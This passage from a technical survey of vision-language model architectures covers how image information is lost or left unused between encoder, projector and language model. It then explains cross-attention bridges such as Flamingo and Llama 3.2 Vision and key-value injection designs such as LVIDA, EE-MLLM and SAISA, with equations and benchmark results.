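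Qwen2.5-VL's error was 1.069 on all five datasets for which the paper reports it, which looks more like a reconstruction network that failed to learn than a projector that discards everything. The paper acknowledges that its experiments cannot separate loss in the projector from weakness in the reconstruction network. The error also depends on the type of reconstruction network. For LLaVA, replacing the simple three-layer network with a transformer raised the error on one dataset from 0.056 to 0.231, and the networks for the other two models were transformers. The ranking of the three models is therefore not very informative, even if compressing an image into fewer tokens does lose some detail.

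Comparisons within one model are safer, and they connect reconstruction error with wrong answers. Li, Tang and colleagues split COCO photographs into quarters by reconstruction error and scored the captions with CIDEr. LLaVA scored 74.0 on the quarter with the highest error and 87.0 on the quarter with the lowest, while Idefics2 scored 40.8 and 66.1. Across all images, though, the correlation between error and caption quality was only −0.077 for LLaVA and −0.214 for Idefics2, and Qwen2.5-VL showed no correlation.

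They also used VizWiz, a set of photographs and questions from blind people, in which annotators have marked the part of each image that contains the answer. LLaVA's accuracy was lower when the reconstruction error was high in the patches containing the answer, and slightly higher when the error was high elsewhere. In one example, someone asks for the fifth number in a picture. The number is 8, but LLaVA answers 18, and several patches on the 8 are among the ten with the highest error in the image. This suggests that the projector sometimes blurs the detail a question depends on. But unusual images could be harder both to reconstruct and to answer questions about, which would produce the same correlation even if the error didn't cause the wrong answers.

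A third approach uses linear probes instead of reconstruction. *Response Wide Shut?* (Chandhok, Fan and colleagues, 2025) trained probes for the same tasks on the outputs of the encoder, the projector and the language model, and compared their accuracy with that of the model's written answers. It also trained probes on shuffled labels to check that the probes were not learning the tasks from scratch. The table shows accuracy for the 7B version of LLaVA-1.5.

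| Task | Encoder probe | Projector probe | Language model probe | Written answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common objects | 98.0% | 97.5% | 92.8% | 93.6% |
| Dog breeds and bird species | 92.1% | 88.0% | 30.0% | 27.3% |
| Counting one to four objects | 93.0% | 94.0% | 81.0% | 81.0% |
| Left, right, above or below | 50.2% | 51.0% | 61.0% | 63.0% |

The projector lowers scores on breeds and species by four points and barely lowers them on the other tasks. The language model then lowers the breed and species scores by another 58 points.

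In the last row, the written answers are more accurate than the probe on the encoder, even though the encoder is the language model's only source of information about the image. Vicuna without any image scored 25.6%, about the same as guessing, so the information behind LLaVA's 63.0% must have passed through the encoder. The probe probably missed it because it used the average of all the patch vectors, which removes most of the information about where each patch was. Chandhok and colleagues instead conclude that the encoder captures spatial arrangement poorly and that the language model's training makes up for some of the loss.

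### Details that arrive but go unused

Larger language models lose somewhat less of the image information. On dog breeds, Chandhok and colleagues found that the accuracy of written answers from LLaVA-NeXT, a successor to LLaVA-1.5, rose from 31.0% with a 7B language model to 49.4% with a 34B one. The probe on the projector scored about 87% with both. They suspect the training data causes the gap between the probe and the written answers, since only 0.17% of LLaVA-1.5's second-stage examples concern dog breeds.

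In *Hidden in plain sight*, Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025) compared whole models with their encoders on six tasks that require little outside knowledge. In one task, a point marked in one picture had to be matched to one of four points in another. To test the encoder alone, they took the patch vector at the marked point and chose the candidate with the most similar vector. To test the whole model, they gave it the pictures with a multiple-choice question, then repeated the question with a blank image. The models were trained on LLaVA-1.5's data with the encoder frozen, so both tests relied on identical features. The results with CLIP follow.

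| Task | Encoder alone | Whole model | Whole model, blank image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching parts of similar objects | 38.4% | 29.7% | 29.8% |
| Matching points in the same scene | 53.2% | 18.1% | 24.5% |
| Which object is closer | 85.2% | 62.3% | 61.8% |
| Matching parts with the same function | 29.5% | 17.1% | 14.9% |
| Matching art styles | 76.1% | 53.8% | 43.9% |
| Finding the odd object out in 3D | 50.3% | 32.8% | 30.7% |

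On most tasks, removing the image barely changed the model's accuracy. DINOv2 was the best encoder on five of the six tasks when tested alone, but the full model built on it was not the best on any of them. Testing encoders only inside language models can therefore give a misleading ranking, and may have led developers to underrate DINOv2.

The comparison is not entirely fair to the language model. The direct test is given the patches to compare, while the model has to find the lettered dots, interpret the question and then compare. Five of the six tasks also involve more than one image, but each of LLaVA's training conversations is about a single image. *DepthLM* supports this objection, identifying the difficulty of pointing to a particular pixel as one of the main obstacles to measuring depth with a vision-language model. With visual markers and ordinary text-based fine-tuning, its models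 reached the accuracy of specialised depth models with no change in architecture.

Fu and colleagues ruled out some other explanations. Their direct tests still worked on visual tokens from the projector and from most layers of the language model, with a few sharp drops in the last layer. Learning a better prompt from 1,000 examples helped only a little. They then fine-tuned the encoder, the projector or the language model on 5,000 examples of each task, changing 16.7 million weights each time. Fine-tuning the language model brought the largest gains on most tasks. It also reduced the model's preference for particular answer letters and made some early layers attend more to the marked points.

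Liu, Kamath and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Representations inside the Language Model*, studied the keys and values of visual tokens, which are what the rest of the model can retrieve from those tokens. In LLaVA-OneVision the image comes before the text, so the question cannot influence the image's keys and values. The researchers tested the values at every layer and head on six tasks, four on outlining objects and two on matching points between images. The best values beat the projector's output on all six, scoring 46.1 compared with 36.9 at matching parts of similar objects, for instance. The language model's layers therefore seem to improve the visual information before it fades in later layers, although picking the best of many heads inflates the scores.

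The SigLIP encoder, before its training as part of LLaVA-OneVision, also beat the projector's output on all six tasks and the best values on three. Unfreezing the encoder can help it learn to keep small print, but here the training and the projection together seem to have removed some other visual detail.

To see how much of this information the model uses, Liu, Kamath and colleagues compared answers derived from the values with the whole model's answers to the same questions. On matching art styles, the answers from the values were right in 81.1% of cases and the model's in 53.8%. Only the values gave the right answer in 33.3% of cases, and only the model did in 6.0%. The 33.3% figure would have been about 37% if the two sets of answers were unrelated, so the model's answers are only weakly related to what its own values contain. The mismatch was smaller on visual similarity (18.5%) and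 on matching parts of objects (7.5%).

Some image keys even reduce accuracy. One group of keys hardly varies from one picture to another, and when Liu, Kamath and colleagues stopped text tokens from attending to these keys in the last ten layers, accuracy on POPE, the hallucination test, rose from 78.1 to 81.2. Blocking such keys in early layers made the model much worse. Text placed before the image can also improve the image values. A sentence describing a picture as a highway at night raised the score for labelling its regions from 63.4 to 68.2, while one describing a city street by day lowered it to 62.1.

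Language models probably learn to ignore useful visual information partly because the usual training objective does little to discourage this. *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?* (2026) measured how much the image lowers the loss in models that process image patches without a separate encoder. The reduction was 3% on screenshots, 6% to 8% on images of text, and 30% to 46% on charts. On images of text, the loss fell by 0.83 nats (a unit of prediction error) over most of training, but replacing the picture with a uniform one never raised it by more than 0.11 nats, so nearly all the improvement came from predicting language better. LLaVA has an encoder and different training data, so these percentages may not apply to it.

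More relevant training can help a model use some of the image information it would otherwise leave unused. *On the Perception Bottleneck of VLMs for Chart Understanding* (2025) reports that LLaVA-1.5 averaged 25.9% on chart tests. A model trained on charts averaged 49.4%, even though it also used a frozen CLIP and its language model was less than a third the size of LLaVA-1.5's.

### What visual tokens look like from inside

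Probes and matching tests only find what a researcher thinks to look for. LatentLens, the method that Krojer and colleagues introduced, is more open-ended. It works as follows:

1. The language model processes about three million short descriptions of images, and software stores the hidden states of their words at eight layers. A word such as "stories" gets a different vector in "a building with many stories" than in a sentence about books.
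2. For each visual token, the software finds the five most similar stored vectors.
3. GPT-5 judges whether any of the five words fits the corresponding part of the image.

The visual token for a patch of a tower, for example, may match the word "clocks" in "stone tower with gold clocks". When a picture contains written words, the closest matches can be those words. An older method, the logit lens, applies the model's output layer to a hidden state to see which token the model would predict. It gave a recognisable meaning for only 24% of visual tokens on average, compared with 68% for LatentLens. One reason is that a prediction of the next word may not describe the current patch. On a patch where LatentLens returned "couch", the logit lens returned "so potato".

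Visual tokens at the input resemble text from deeper layers, but how deep depends on the model. With OLMo and SigLIP, most of the closest text matches came from layer 8. With Qwen2 and SigLIP, most came from layer 16, regardless of which layer the visual token was taken from.

The method reveals less about fine detail. GPT-5 accepted a word if it fitted the patch or its eight neighbours, was only related in concept, or described something elsewhere in the image. Its judgements agreed reasonably well with people's (a kappa of 0.68, where 1 is perfect agreement). But a match with "clocks" does not show whether the vector also contains the time on the clock face. In finished models, the average share of recognisable tokens ranged from 86% for the open model Molmo-7B-D, through 55–62% for LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL-7B, to 33–35% for LLaVA-NeXT-34B and Qwen2.5-VL-32B.

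An interpretable visual token is not necessarily useful to the model. Tokens from DINOv2 were about as interpretable as those from CLIP and SigLIP, but the models that used DINOv2 wrote much worse captions. Krojer and colleagues say they have not tested whether the meanings found in the tokens affect what the model does.

### What decoding can prove

A successful probe, with a control such as shuffled labels, shows that information is present in a form the probe can read. A failed probe is much weaker evidence that the information is absent, because the researcher may have chosen the wrong method, as the averaged features in the spatial test illustrate. Neither probes nor attention maps establish whether the model uses the information. *Seeing but Not Believing* finds that deeper layers often attend to the part of the image that contains the evidence even when the model answers incorrectly.

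To show that a model uses some information, one has to change that information and check whether the output changes. *Modality Collapse as Mismatched Decoding* (Billa, 2026) did this by removing particular directions from the projector's output. In a speech model that also inserts projected tokens, five directions along which text hardly varies held 97.6% of the variation. Removing them slightly improved the language model's predictions, lowering the loss by 0.1%. Removing five directions along which text does vary, which held 1.8% of the variation, raised the loss by 1.0%. An image model with DINOv2 showed a similar pattern. A probe might well recover information from the directions whose removal improved the predictions.

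Interventions can also mislead. If a researcher replaces visual tokens with random noise, accuracy may fall because the noise is unlike anything the language model has processed, rather than because the model needed the image. *The Alignment Illusion in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) therefore also tested 13 models with tokens from a real but unrelated picture. This lowered accuracy more than removing the visual content, by a median of 2.9 percentage points in models with fewer than 3 billion parameters and by more in larger ones. So these models process the visual tokens they receive, even when the tokens are irrelevant to the question.

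## How does a cross-attention bridge work?

A cross-attention bridge keeps the image out of the token sequence and adds layers that let the text attend to it. In *Flamingo* (2022), Alayrac, Donahue and colleagues at DeepMind used this design to connect a frozen image encoder to frozen language models with up to 70 billion parameters. Training updates only two new parts, a module that condenses the image features and the added cross-attention layers.

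### The Perceiver Resampler

Flamingo's image encoder is a convolutional network, trained with a contrastive loss like CLIP's. It outputs a grid of features, and larger images and videos produce more of them. The Perceiver Resampler turns any number of features into 64 vectors.

The Resampler is a transformer with six layers, a width of 1,536 and about 194 million parameters. It starts from 64 learned vectors, called latents, which are the same for every image. In each layer the latents form the queries, while the image features and the latents together supply the keys and values. Leaving out normalisation, a layer computes

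$$Z \leftarrow Z + \text{Attention}(Q\!:Z;\;\; K,V\!:[X_f\,\|\,Z])$$

$$Z \leftarrow Z + \text{FFN}(Z)$$

where $X_f$ is the list of image features and $Z$ holds the 64 latents. After six layers, $Z$ is the output. Including the latents among the keys and values lets them exchange information with each other, which Alayrac and colleagues found slightly better than attending to the image alone.

The output doesn't depend on the user's question, so the language model has to use the same 64 vectors for any question that follows. The number of vectors is also the same for every image, whether it shows a page of small print or a dog.

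Alayrac and colleagues tested the parts of their design on a 3-billion-parameter Flamingo with shortened training. They calculated an overall score by dividing each result by the best published one and averaging over five tests of captioning and question answering. The full design scored 70.7. Replacing the Resampler with a simple feed-forward network lowered the score to 66.6, and replacing it with an ordinary transformer lowered it to 66.7. Both replacements were also slower. None of the five tests focuses on reading text, where a limit of 64 vectors would probably matter most.

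### Gated layers between frozen ones

The text gets access to the 64 vectors through new layers placed between the frozen layers of the language model. Let $h$ be the residual streams of the text tokens and $X$ the Resampler's output. Each new layer makes two updates:

$$h' = h + \tanh(\alpha)\,\text{CrossAttn}(h, X)$$

$$h'' = h' + \tanh(\beta)\,\text{FFN}(h')$$

The first update brings in information from the image, and the second passes the text tokens through an added FFN. The result $h''$ then goes into the next frozen layer. Each new layer has its own gates $\alpha$ and $\beta$, which are single trained numbers that start at zero.

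Since $\tanh(0)=0$, at the start of training $h'=h$ and $h''=h$. Every frozen layer therefore receives the same input, and produces the same output, as it would without the bridge. Before training, Flamingo thus assigns the same next-token probabilities as the original language model, whatever the image. *Zero-Gated Cross-Attention* (2026) checked this for a similar bridge and measured a maximum difference of exactly zero. Without the gates, the new layers' random initial weights would add noise to the residual stream, and all the later frozen layers would have to process it.

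A gate at zero can still learn. The gradient of the loss $L$ with respect to $\alpha$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \alpha} = (1-\tanh^2\alpha)\,\left\langle \frac{\partial L}{\partial h'},\ \text{CrossAttn}(h,X)\right\rangle$$

where the angle brackets stand for a dot product. At $\alpha=0$ the first factor is 1, so the gate moves whenever adding some of the cross-attention output would change the loss. The gradient for the weights inside the cross-attention contains the factor $\tanh(\alpha)$, which is zero, so those weights get a learning signal only after the gate has moved. In the 3B Flamingo, the gates grew quickly in all 24 new layers and tended to grow more in the deeper ones. Alayrac and colleagues caution against reading much into the difference, because the vectors being gated may also vary in size with depth.

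The table shows how other changes affected the 3B model's overall score.

| Change to the 3B Flamingo | Overall score |
|---|---|
| None (a new layer before every frozen layer) | 70.7 |
| No tanh gates | 66.5 |
| Ordinary cross-attention from the original transformer | 66.9 |
| New layer before every second frozen layer | 68.2 |
| New layer before every fourth frozen layer | 68.8 |
| One new layer, in the middle | 59.8 |
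| Language model fine-tuned as well | 62.7 |

Training also became unstable without the gates. The version with ordinary cross-attention has 0.8 billion fewer parameters, about the size of the 24 added FFNs, so its lower score probably shows roughly how much those FFNs contribute. Adding a layer before every fourth frozen layer instead of every one lowered the score by 1.9 points but cut the time per training step from 1.74 to 1.02 seconds. The larger Flamingos therefore space the added layers further apart, with one before every fourth frozen layer in the 9B model and every seventh in the 80B model. Alayrac and colleagues give no error bars, so the small gap between adding a layer before every second and every fourth frozen layer is little evidence of a real difference.

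Fine-tuning the language model also hurt performance, as it had with Frozen. The score fell by eight points, which Alayrac and colleagues attribute to the model forgetting some of what it learned in its original training.

### Which image a text token can attend to

Flamingo's training data includes web pages that alternate between text and images. A mask in the cross-attention layers lets each text token attend only to the vectors of the last image before it. Alayrac and colleagues define a function $\phi(\ell)$ that gives the index of that image for the token at position $\ell$, or 0 if no image comes before it.

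Suppose a user supplies two invoices and then asks which total is higher. The question's tokens can attend directly to the second invoice but not to the first. Information about the first can reach them only through the language model's ordinary self-attention, from text tokens between the two images that attended to the first one. Those tokens come before the question, so the model has to encode the first invoice's total in them without any information from the question.

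The rule has practical advantages. Each token attends to only one image, however many the prompt contains, and Flamingo benefited from prompts with 32 images although its training sequences had at most five. When Alayrac and colleagues let tokens attend to all earlier images, the overall score fell from 70.7 to 63.5. They suggest that the model could not clearly tell the different images' vectors apart. Numbering the images also worked less well than the rule.

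A caption on a web page can come before or after its image. Training therefore linked the text of half the pages to the next image instead of the previous one. This scored slightly higher than always using the previous image (70.7 against 69.6), even though it must often have linked text to the wrong image.

*CASA* (Böhle, Royer and colleagues, 2025) calls the text between two images a window and describes a way to carry more information from one window to the next. The method places "gist tokens" directly after each image. These tokens have no meaning as text, but they attend to the image in the cross-attention layers, and later text can attend to them through self-attention. They become a compressed record of the image and take up a few places in the sequence. The end-of-image marker that many chat formats already contain can serve as a gist token.

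Another option is to keep all earlier images available and give the model better information about their order. *mPLUG-Owl3* (Ye, Xu and colleagues, 2024) does this with rotary position embeddings, which rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position. All patches of an image share the position of its placeholder in the text. With this change, accuracy on NLVR2, a test about pairs of photographs, rose from 54.9% to 59.5%. The paper does not compare this method with Flamingo's last-image rule, so it is unclear whether that rule would also have helped the model.

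### Why the Q-Former belongs with token insertion

The words "cross-attention" also appear in descriptions of BLIP-2, a system from Salesforce, but its language model has no bridge. Li, Li and colleagues (2023), in *BLIP-2*, placed a module called the Q-Former between a frozen image encoder and a frozen language model. It works as follows:

1. The Q-Former starts from 32 learned queries, each of width 768.
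2. The queries attend to each other in every layer, and to the image features in every other layer.
3. A trained matrix projects the 32 results to the language model's width.
4. Software places these vectors before the text embeddings in the input sequence.

BLIP-2 does all its cross-attention in the Q-Former, before the language model starts. The language model then processes the Q-Former's 32 output vectors just like LLaVA's visual tokens, so BLIP-2 uses token insertion with a more elaborate projector. The Q-Former's queries are learned parameters, like those in Flamingo's Resampler, whereas a cross-attention bridge forms its queries from text tokens inside the language model.

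*An Introduction to Vision-Language Modeling* (2024) describes a similar arrangement in Alibaba's Qwen-VL, where a single cross-attention layer compresses the image to 256 vectors that enter the language model. A resampler can therefore be used in either design, depending on where its output goes.

The Q-Former has 188 million parameters and, unlike Flamingo's Resampler, is trained partly without the language model. In its first training stage, it learns to match images with captions, tell true pairs from false ones, and generate captions from its 32 queries. Li, Li and colleagues intended these tasks to make the queries extract the visual information most relevant to text. With CLIP ViT-L/14 at 224 pixels, the Q-Former also reduces the encoder's output from 257 × 1,024 numbers to 32 × 768, or about 9% as many.

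### The weights in one added layer

A Flamingo-style layer is much larger than LLaVA's projector. Take a language model of width $D = 4{,}096$, and assume that the image vectors have the same width. The cross-attention needs four matrices, for the queries, keys, values and output, each with $D^2$ weights. The FFN expands each vector to $4D$ and back, which takes $8D^2$ weights:

$$4D^2 + 8D^2 = 12 \times 4{,}096^2 \approx 201 \text{ million}$$

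The gates add two more weights. LLaVA-1.5's projector has about 21 million weights, so one added layer is nearly ten times as large. Ten layers, as in Flamingo-9B, would have about 2.0 billion weights. Alayrac and colleagues report 1.6 billion for that model in one place and 1.8 billion in another. The formula gives 9.7 billion for the twelve layers of their largest model, which has a width of 8,192, and they report 10 billion.

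During training, Flamingo's optimiser stores two running averages for each trained weight. The weight and both averages take four bytes each, so one added layer of width 4,096 needs 2.4 GB before counting gradients, compared with 0.25 GB for LLaVA-1.5's projector. A bridge also has more weights to train from scratch. Flamingo trained on over two billion images and videos with text, while LLaVA's first stage used 595,000 image-caption pairs. But LLaVA's second stage updates the whole language model, and a 7B model has more than three times as many weights as ten added layers.

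### Later bridges

Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision uses a cross-attention bridge. Hugging Face's *Mllama* documentation lists 11B and 90B versions, released in September 2024 and based on the text-only Llama 3.1. The architecture comes from *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). *EVLM* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, July 2024) presents a bridge from the Chinese company Kuaishou that stays close to Flamingo. mPLUG-Owl3, from Alibaba, and *StreamChat* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2024), a system for live video, depart further from Flamingo.

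| System | Where cross-attention takes place | Gate | Language model's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flamingo | New layers before every, every fourth or every seventh layer | tanh, starting at zero | Frozen |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | New layers after every fourth layer | tanh | Frozen |
| EVLM | New layers before every layer | As in Flamingo | Frozen |
| mPLUG-Owl3 | Inside four existing layers, alongside self-attention | Computed from the text | Trained after the first stage |
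| StreamChat | New blocks that share weights with self-attention | Linear | Trained in the last stage |

### More detail from the encoder

Llama 3.2 Vision has no resampler for still images, so text tokens attend to every patch. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that images in the training data averaged 2,308 visual tokens, while their accompanying text averaged only 192. Contrastively trained encoders tend to lose details of location, so to recover them Meta concatenated features from five intermediate layers of the encoder with those from the last layer. Each layer produces 1,280 numbers per patch, for a total of 6 × 1,280 = 7,680. Meta also added eight layers to the encoder and kept training it along with the bridge, which helped especially with reading text.

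Meta kept the language model's weights frozen throughout, so that adding images could not affect its answers to text alone. Freezing also let two teams work in parallel. Meta first trained the bridge on the base language model, then swapped in the weights of the version tuned to follow instructions and continued training the bridge.

A configuration file on Hugging Face for a model derived from the 11B version lists cross-attention in eight of its 40 layers. The width is again 4,096. The FFN is larger than Flamingo's and has a third matrix, but the key and value matrices are smaller because groups of query heads share keys and values. The sizes in another such file give about 218 million weights per added layer, or 1.7 billion for all eight. The 90B version has cross-attention in 20 of its 100 layers. For the 405B Llama 3, which Meta didn't release with vision, the added layers have about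 100 billion parameters, more than the entire largest Flamingo model.

EVLM also uses features from several depths of its encoder, but it sends eight sets of features to different cross-attention layers instead of joining them. Based on the sizes in the paper's compute estimate, each added layer has roughly 40 million weights, compared with 315 million for a Flamingo-style layer at the same width of 5,120.

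Two smaller changes in EVLM address weaknesses of Flamingo's attention. EVLM marks the place of an image with 16 learned tokens instead of Flamingo's single tag. These tokens can attend to the image and carry information about it to later text, much like gist tokens. EVLM also adds all-zero vectors to each list of image features. Softmax weights add up to one, so a text token normally has to take in some mixture of image values even if it has nothing to do with the image. If the key and value matrices have no bias terms, a zero vector gets a score of zero from any query and adds nothing to the output. A token with strongly negative scores for the real patches can then put most of its weight on the zero vectors.

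### Reusing the language model's attention

Ye and colleagues criticise Flamingo's layers for adding many parameters and not using what the language model has already learned. Their model, mPLUG-Owl3, puts cross-attention inside four of the language model's existing layers. Text tokens reuse their self-attention queries to attend to the image. Only the key and value matrices for images are new, and they start as copies of the language model's own. At width $D = 4{,}096$ with full-sized matrices, this would take $2D^2$, or about 34 million, weights per layer instead of 201 million. The image and the text still have separate softmaxes, so attention weight on an image patch does not reduce the weight on a word.

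Adding more of these layers did not consistently help in Ye and colleagues' tests. On GQA, the model scored 55.1 with two layers, 57.6 with four and 56.2 with eight. On TextVQA, the score fell from 51.3 with two layers to 50.0 with four and 48.3 with eight.

StreamChat's cross-attention blocks share their parameters with the language model's self-attention. When Liu, Yu and colleagues gave the blocks separate parameters, training became unstable and TextVQA accuracy fell from 63.3% to 46.9%. Their test runs were short, so longer training might close some of that gap. Still, the result suggests that attention weights learned on text are a useful starting point for attending to images, at least after a projector has adapted the image features.

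### Gates that vary with the text

Flamingo's gate multiplies the image information by the same number for every token in a layer. In mPLUG-Owl3, the gate depends on the token. Let $s$ be the self-attention output for a token and $c$ its cross-attention output. The model computes

$$g = \text{sigmoid}(W^{\top}s), \qquad h_{\text{fused}} = g\,c + (1-g)\,s$$

where $W$ is trained and the sigmoid function gives a value between 0 and 1. A word such as "red" can thus take in more from the image than a word such as "of". Adding this gate to a basic version of the design raised GQA accuracy from 53.3% to 55.7% and TextVQA from 44.6% to 49.3%. *Looking to Learn* (2025) uses both the text and the cross-attention output to compute the gate, with versions that set one value per token or a separate value for each number in the vector.

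However, the bridge no longer leaves the language model unchanged at the start of training, because a sigmoid never reaches zero. If $W$ starts near zero, $g$ is about 0.5, which halves the self-attention output. Ye and colleagues train the language model in later stages, so it can adapt.

StreamChat uses a linear gate, a plain multiplier that starts small. Liu, Yu and colleagues argue that tanh gates suffer from vanishing gradients. The slope of tanh is 1 at zero but only about 0.07 at $\alpha = 2$, so a gate that has grown large almost stops learning. The tanh gate learned faster early in training, but the linear gate scored higher on six of nine final tests. It gained 2.6 points on TextVQA and 1.3 on AI2D, a test about science diagrams. The other image and video scores differed by less than a point in either direction.

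### Updating the image as the text passes through

In Flamingo and Llama 3.2 Vision, every cross-attention layer receives the same image vectors, although the text vectors change from layer to layer. StreamChat adds a separate FFN after each cross-attention block to update the image vectors before the next block uses them. These FFNs start as copies of the language model's own. The image vectors still form no queries, so they receive no information from each other or from the text. The FFNs made little difference on images and a somewhat larger one on video. Böhle and colleagues found that such updates greatly increase training memory.

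Keeping the image outside the sequence also makes it easy to replace. StreamChat keeps encoding new video frames while it writes an answer, and at each step it attends to the latest ones. If someone in the video picks up a pan halfway through an answer, the rest of the answer can mention the pan. Text and frames from the same moment share a position in time, and during training a mask prevents each word from attending to later frames.

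## What changes when image features are injected as keys and values?

With key-value injection, text tokens attend to the image and to the text in a single step, inside the language model's existing attention layers. mPLUG-Owl3 comes close to this design, but it computes two separate attention outputs and then mixes them.

Let $H$ hold the residual streams of the text tokens at some layer, and let $K_v$ and $V_v$ be the keys and values from the image. The layer computes $Q_t = HW_Q$, $K_t = HW_K$ and $V_t = HW_V$ from the text as usual, and then

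$$O=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q_t\,[K_v\,\|\,K_t]^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}+M\right)[V_v\,\|\,V_t]$$

where $M$ is the causal mask. With 576 patches and 20 text tokens, there are 596 keys but only 20 queries, so $O$ has 20 rows, one for each text token. Only the text tokens then go through the FFN. The image forms no queries, so its patches receive no information from the text or from each other.

### How it relates to the other two designs

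One can derive this design from LLaVA by deleting part of the computation. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ViCA*, split an ordinary self-attention layer into its visual and text parts. Let $X$ hold the visual tokens that enter the layer, and suppose the image comes before the text. Leaving out normalisation and the output matrix, the layer computes

$$X' = X + A_{XX}\,XW_V$$

$$H' = H + A_{HX}\,XW_V + A_{HH}\,HW_V$$

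where $A_{HX}$ holds the attention weights of text tokens on patches, and the other two matrices hold the weights within the image and within the text. Both results then pass through the FFN.

The equation for $H'$ is already key-value injection, with $K_v = XW_K$ and $V_v = XW_V$. The visual updates affect the text only by changing the $X$ that enters the next layer. If we delete them, along with the visual part of the FFN, every layer receives the same $X$, and the equations for the text tokens stay the same. The first layer's output for the text tokens is also unchanged. LLaVA's visual updates in the last layer don't affect the answer, because no later layer uses them.

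In the layers between, the deletion does remove the processing that improved the visual values in Liu, Kamath and colleagues' tests of LLaVA-OneVision. With key-value injection, the patches can exchange information only in the image encoder. The text tokens can still combine information from many patches, and their queries can depend on the question.

The difference from a cross-attention bridge is the single softmax. For one text token with query $q$, let $Z_v$ be the sum of the exponentiated scores of all the patches, and $Z_t$ the same sum for the text. The attention output is then

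$$o = g\,\text{Attn}(q,K_v,V_v)+(1-g)\,\text{Attn}(q,K_t,V_t),\qquad g=\frac{Z_v}{Z_v+Z_t}$$

Key-value injection is therefore equivalent to mixing cross-attention and self-attention with a gate $g$. This gate has no weights of its own and takes a different value for each token and head.

As a result, text and image compete for attention. If all 596 scores in the example were equal, the image would get 97% of the weight. If each text token scored 3 points higher than each patch, the image's share would fall to 59%. Text and image also compete in LLaVA, but not in a bridge. This competition could dilute the text when an image has thousands of patches, but it also lets a word unrelated to the picture put nearly all its weight on other words. EVLM had to add all-zero vectors to give its text tokens a similar option.

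### Separate projections in every layer: LVIDA

Five systems use this idea, and they differ mainly in how they make the image's keys and values.

| System | Image vectors at each layer | Key and value matrices | Layers that use the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| LVIDA | The encoder's output | New ones for the image | All |
| EE-MLLM | Visual tokens updated without attention | The language model's | All |
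| SAISA | Output of a separate projector for that layer | The language model's | All |
| ViCA | The same projected tokens throughout | The language model's | 8 of 32 (7B version) |
| δ-Vision | Projected tokens plus a small correction | The language model's, frozen | All |

Zhang, Li and colleagues, in *Layer-wise Vision Injection with Disentangled Attention for Efficient LVLMs*, describe LVIDA's procedure as follows:

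1. The image encoder produces the patch vectors once, and software looks up the text embeddings.
2. In each layer, the language model's own matrices turn the text vectors into queries, keys and values.
3. Two further matrices, specific to that layer, turn the encoder's patch vectors into image keys and values.
4. The layer adds position information to the text queries and text keys, but not to the image keys.
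5. It joins the image keys to the text keys and the image values to the text values, applies the mask and computes attention for the text queries.
6. The FFN transforms the text vectors, and the next layer repeats the process from step 2 with the same patch vectors.

The printed algorithm leaves out the residual additions, though a pretrained language model would hardly work without them.

The new matrices also replace LLaVA's projector, since they map directly from the encoder's width to that of the keys and values. With SigLIP vectors of width 1,152 and a 7B Vicuna, the two matrices for one layer have 2 × 1,152 × 4,096 weights, or about 9.4 million. All 32 layers need about 302 million, about 1.5 times as many as a single Flamingo-style layer of the same width.

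The image needs to be available through much of the network. With a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, LVIDA scored 50.6 on TextVQA and 59.6 on GQA. When Zhang and colleagues stopped injecting the image after half of the layers, the scores fell to 41.8 and 53.1. When they injected it only in the first layer, the scores dropped to 39.5 and 50.3.

It is less clear that the image needs its own key and value matrices. Zhang and colleagues compare these with "vanilla" projections, but the vanilla row has the same scores and computing cost as the original token-insertion model. The models being compared therefore differ in their whole design, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the matrices.

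### Reusing the language model's weights: EE-MLLM

EE-MLLM needs no new weights beyond a LLaVA-style projector. Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *EE-MLLM*, use the language model's own key and value matrices for the image, and update the visual tokens between layers with what they call an aligner:

$$X' = X + XW_VW_O$$

$$X'' = X' + \text{FFN}(X')$$

Here $W_O$ is the output matrix of the attention layer. An ordinary layer computes the same thing for a token that can attend only to itself, because a softmax over one score gives a weight of 1. EE-MLLM is thus equivalent to LLaVA with a mask that stops the patches from attending to each other. It only partly fits the definition of key-value injection because the visual tokens still pass through every FFN, which also limits how much computation it saves.

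Ma and colleagues tested what the aligner contributes by removing it and training again. Without it, every layer receives the same visual tokens, and the system becomes pure key-value injection. The average over five tests fell from 34.5 to 33.5 with 336-pixel images. With 672-pixel images, which none of these versions had trained on, it fell from 41.8 to 39.3, and ChartQA alone fell from 24.0 to 19.7. Removing only the aligner's FFN was slightly worse than removing the whole aligner, with an average of 38.4 on the larger images. So the FFNs seem to improve the visual tokens, especially for charts and documents.

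The full version of EE-MLLM beat LLaVA-1.6 on TextVQA (69.0 against 64.4) and ChartQA (68.4 against 55.4). These results are weak evidence about the design, because Ma and colleagues trained the model on three million examples that included ChartQA's training data and some in-house data on reading text. Their comparison with LLaVA-1.5 is more informative because both models used the same language model, encoder and data. EE-MLLM averaged 47.1 over eight tests at 336 pixels, against 48.1 for LLaVA-1.5. At 672 pixels the averages were 53.1 and 54.4, and EE-MLLM trailed most on OCRBench and ChartQA, by 2.8 points each.

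### A projector for every layer: SAISA

In *SAISA* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the visual tokens also skip the FFNs. *SAISA* first tests a smaller change to LLaVA-1.5, removing only the attention among visual tokens. The retrained model scored slightly higher than the original on all six reported tests, including a rise from 53.4 to 56.0 on OK-VQA, which asks questions that need outside knowledge. None of the six tests focuses on reading text.

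The complete SAISA gives each layer its own two-layer projector:

$$X_l = \text{GELU}(ZW_{l,1})\,W_{l,2}$$

where $Z$ is the encoder's output. The layer then applies its usual key and value matrices to $X_l$. The image vectors can therefore differ from layer to layer, as they do in LLaVA, but each layer computes them directly from the encoder's output. With CLIP and a 7B Vicuna, one of these projectors is the size of LLaVA-1.5's, about 21 million weights, so all 32 have about 671 million. Yuan and colleagues list this as a limitation.

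Using 32 separate projectors adds so many new weights that they are hard to train on LLaVA's 558,000 captioned images. Yuan and colleagues therefore first train one projector that all the layers share, then copy it 32 times and train the copies separately in the second stage, along with the language model. Training 32 separate projectors from the start lowered the score on MMBench, a broad multiple-choice test, from 65.7 to 59.2.

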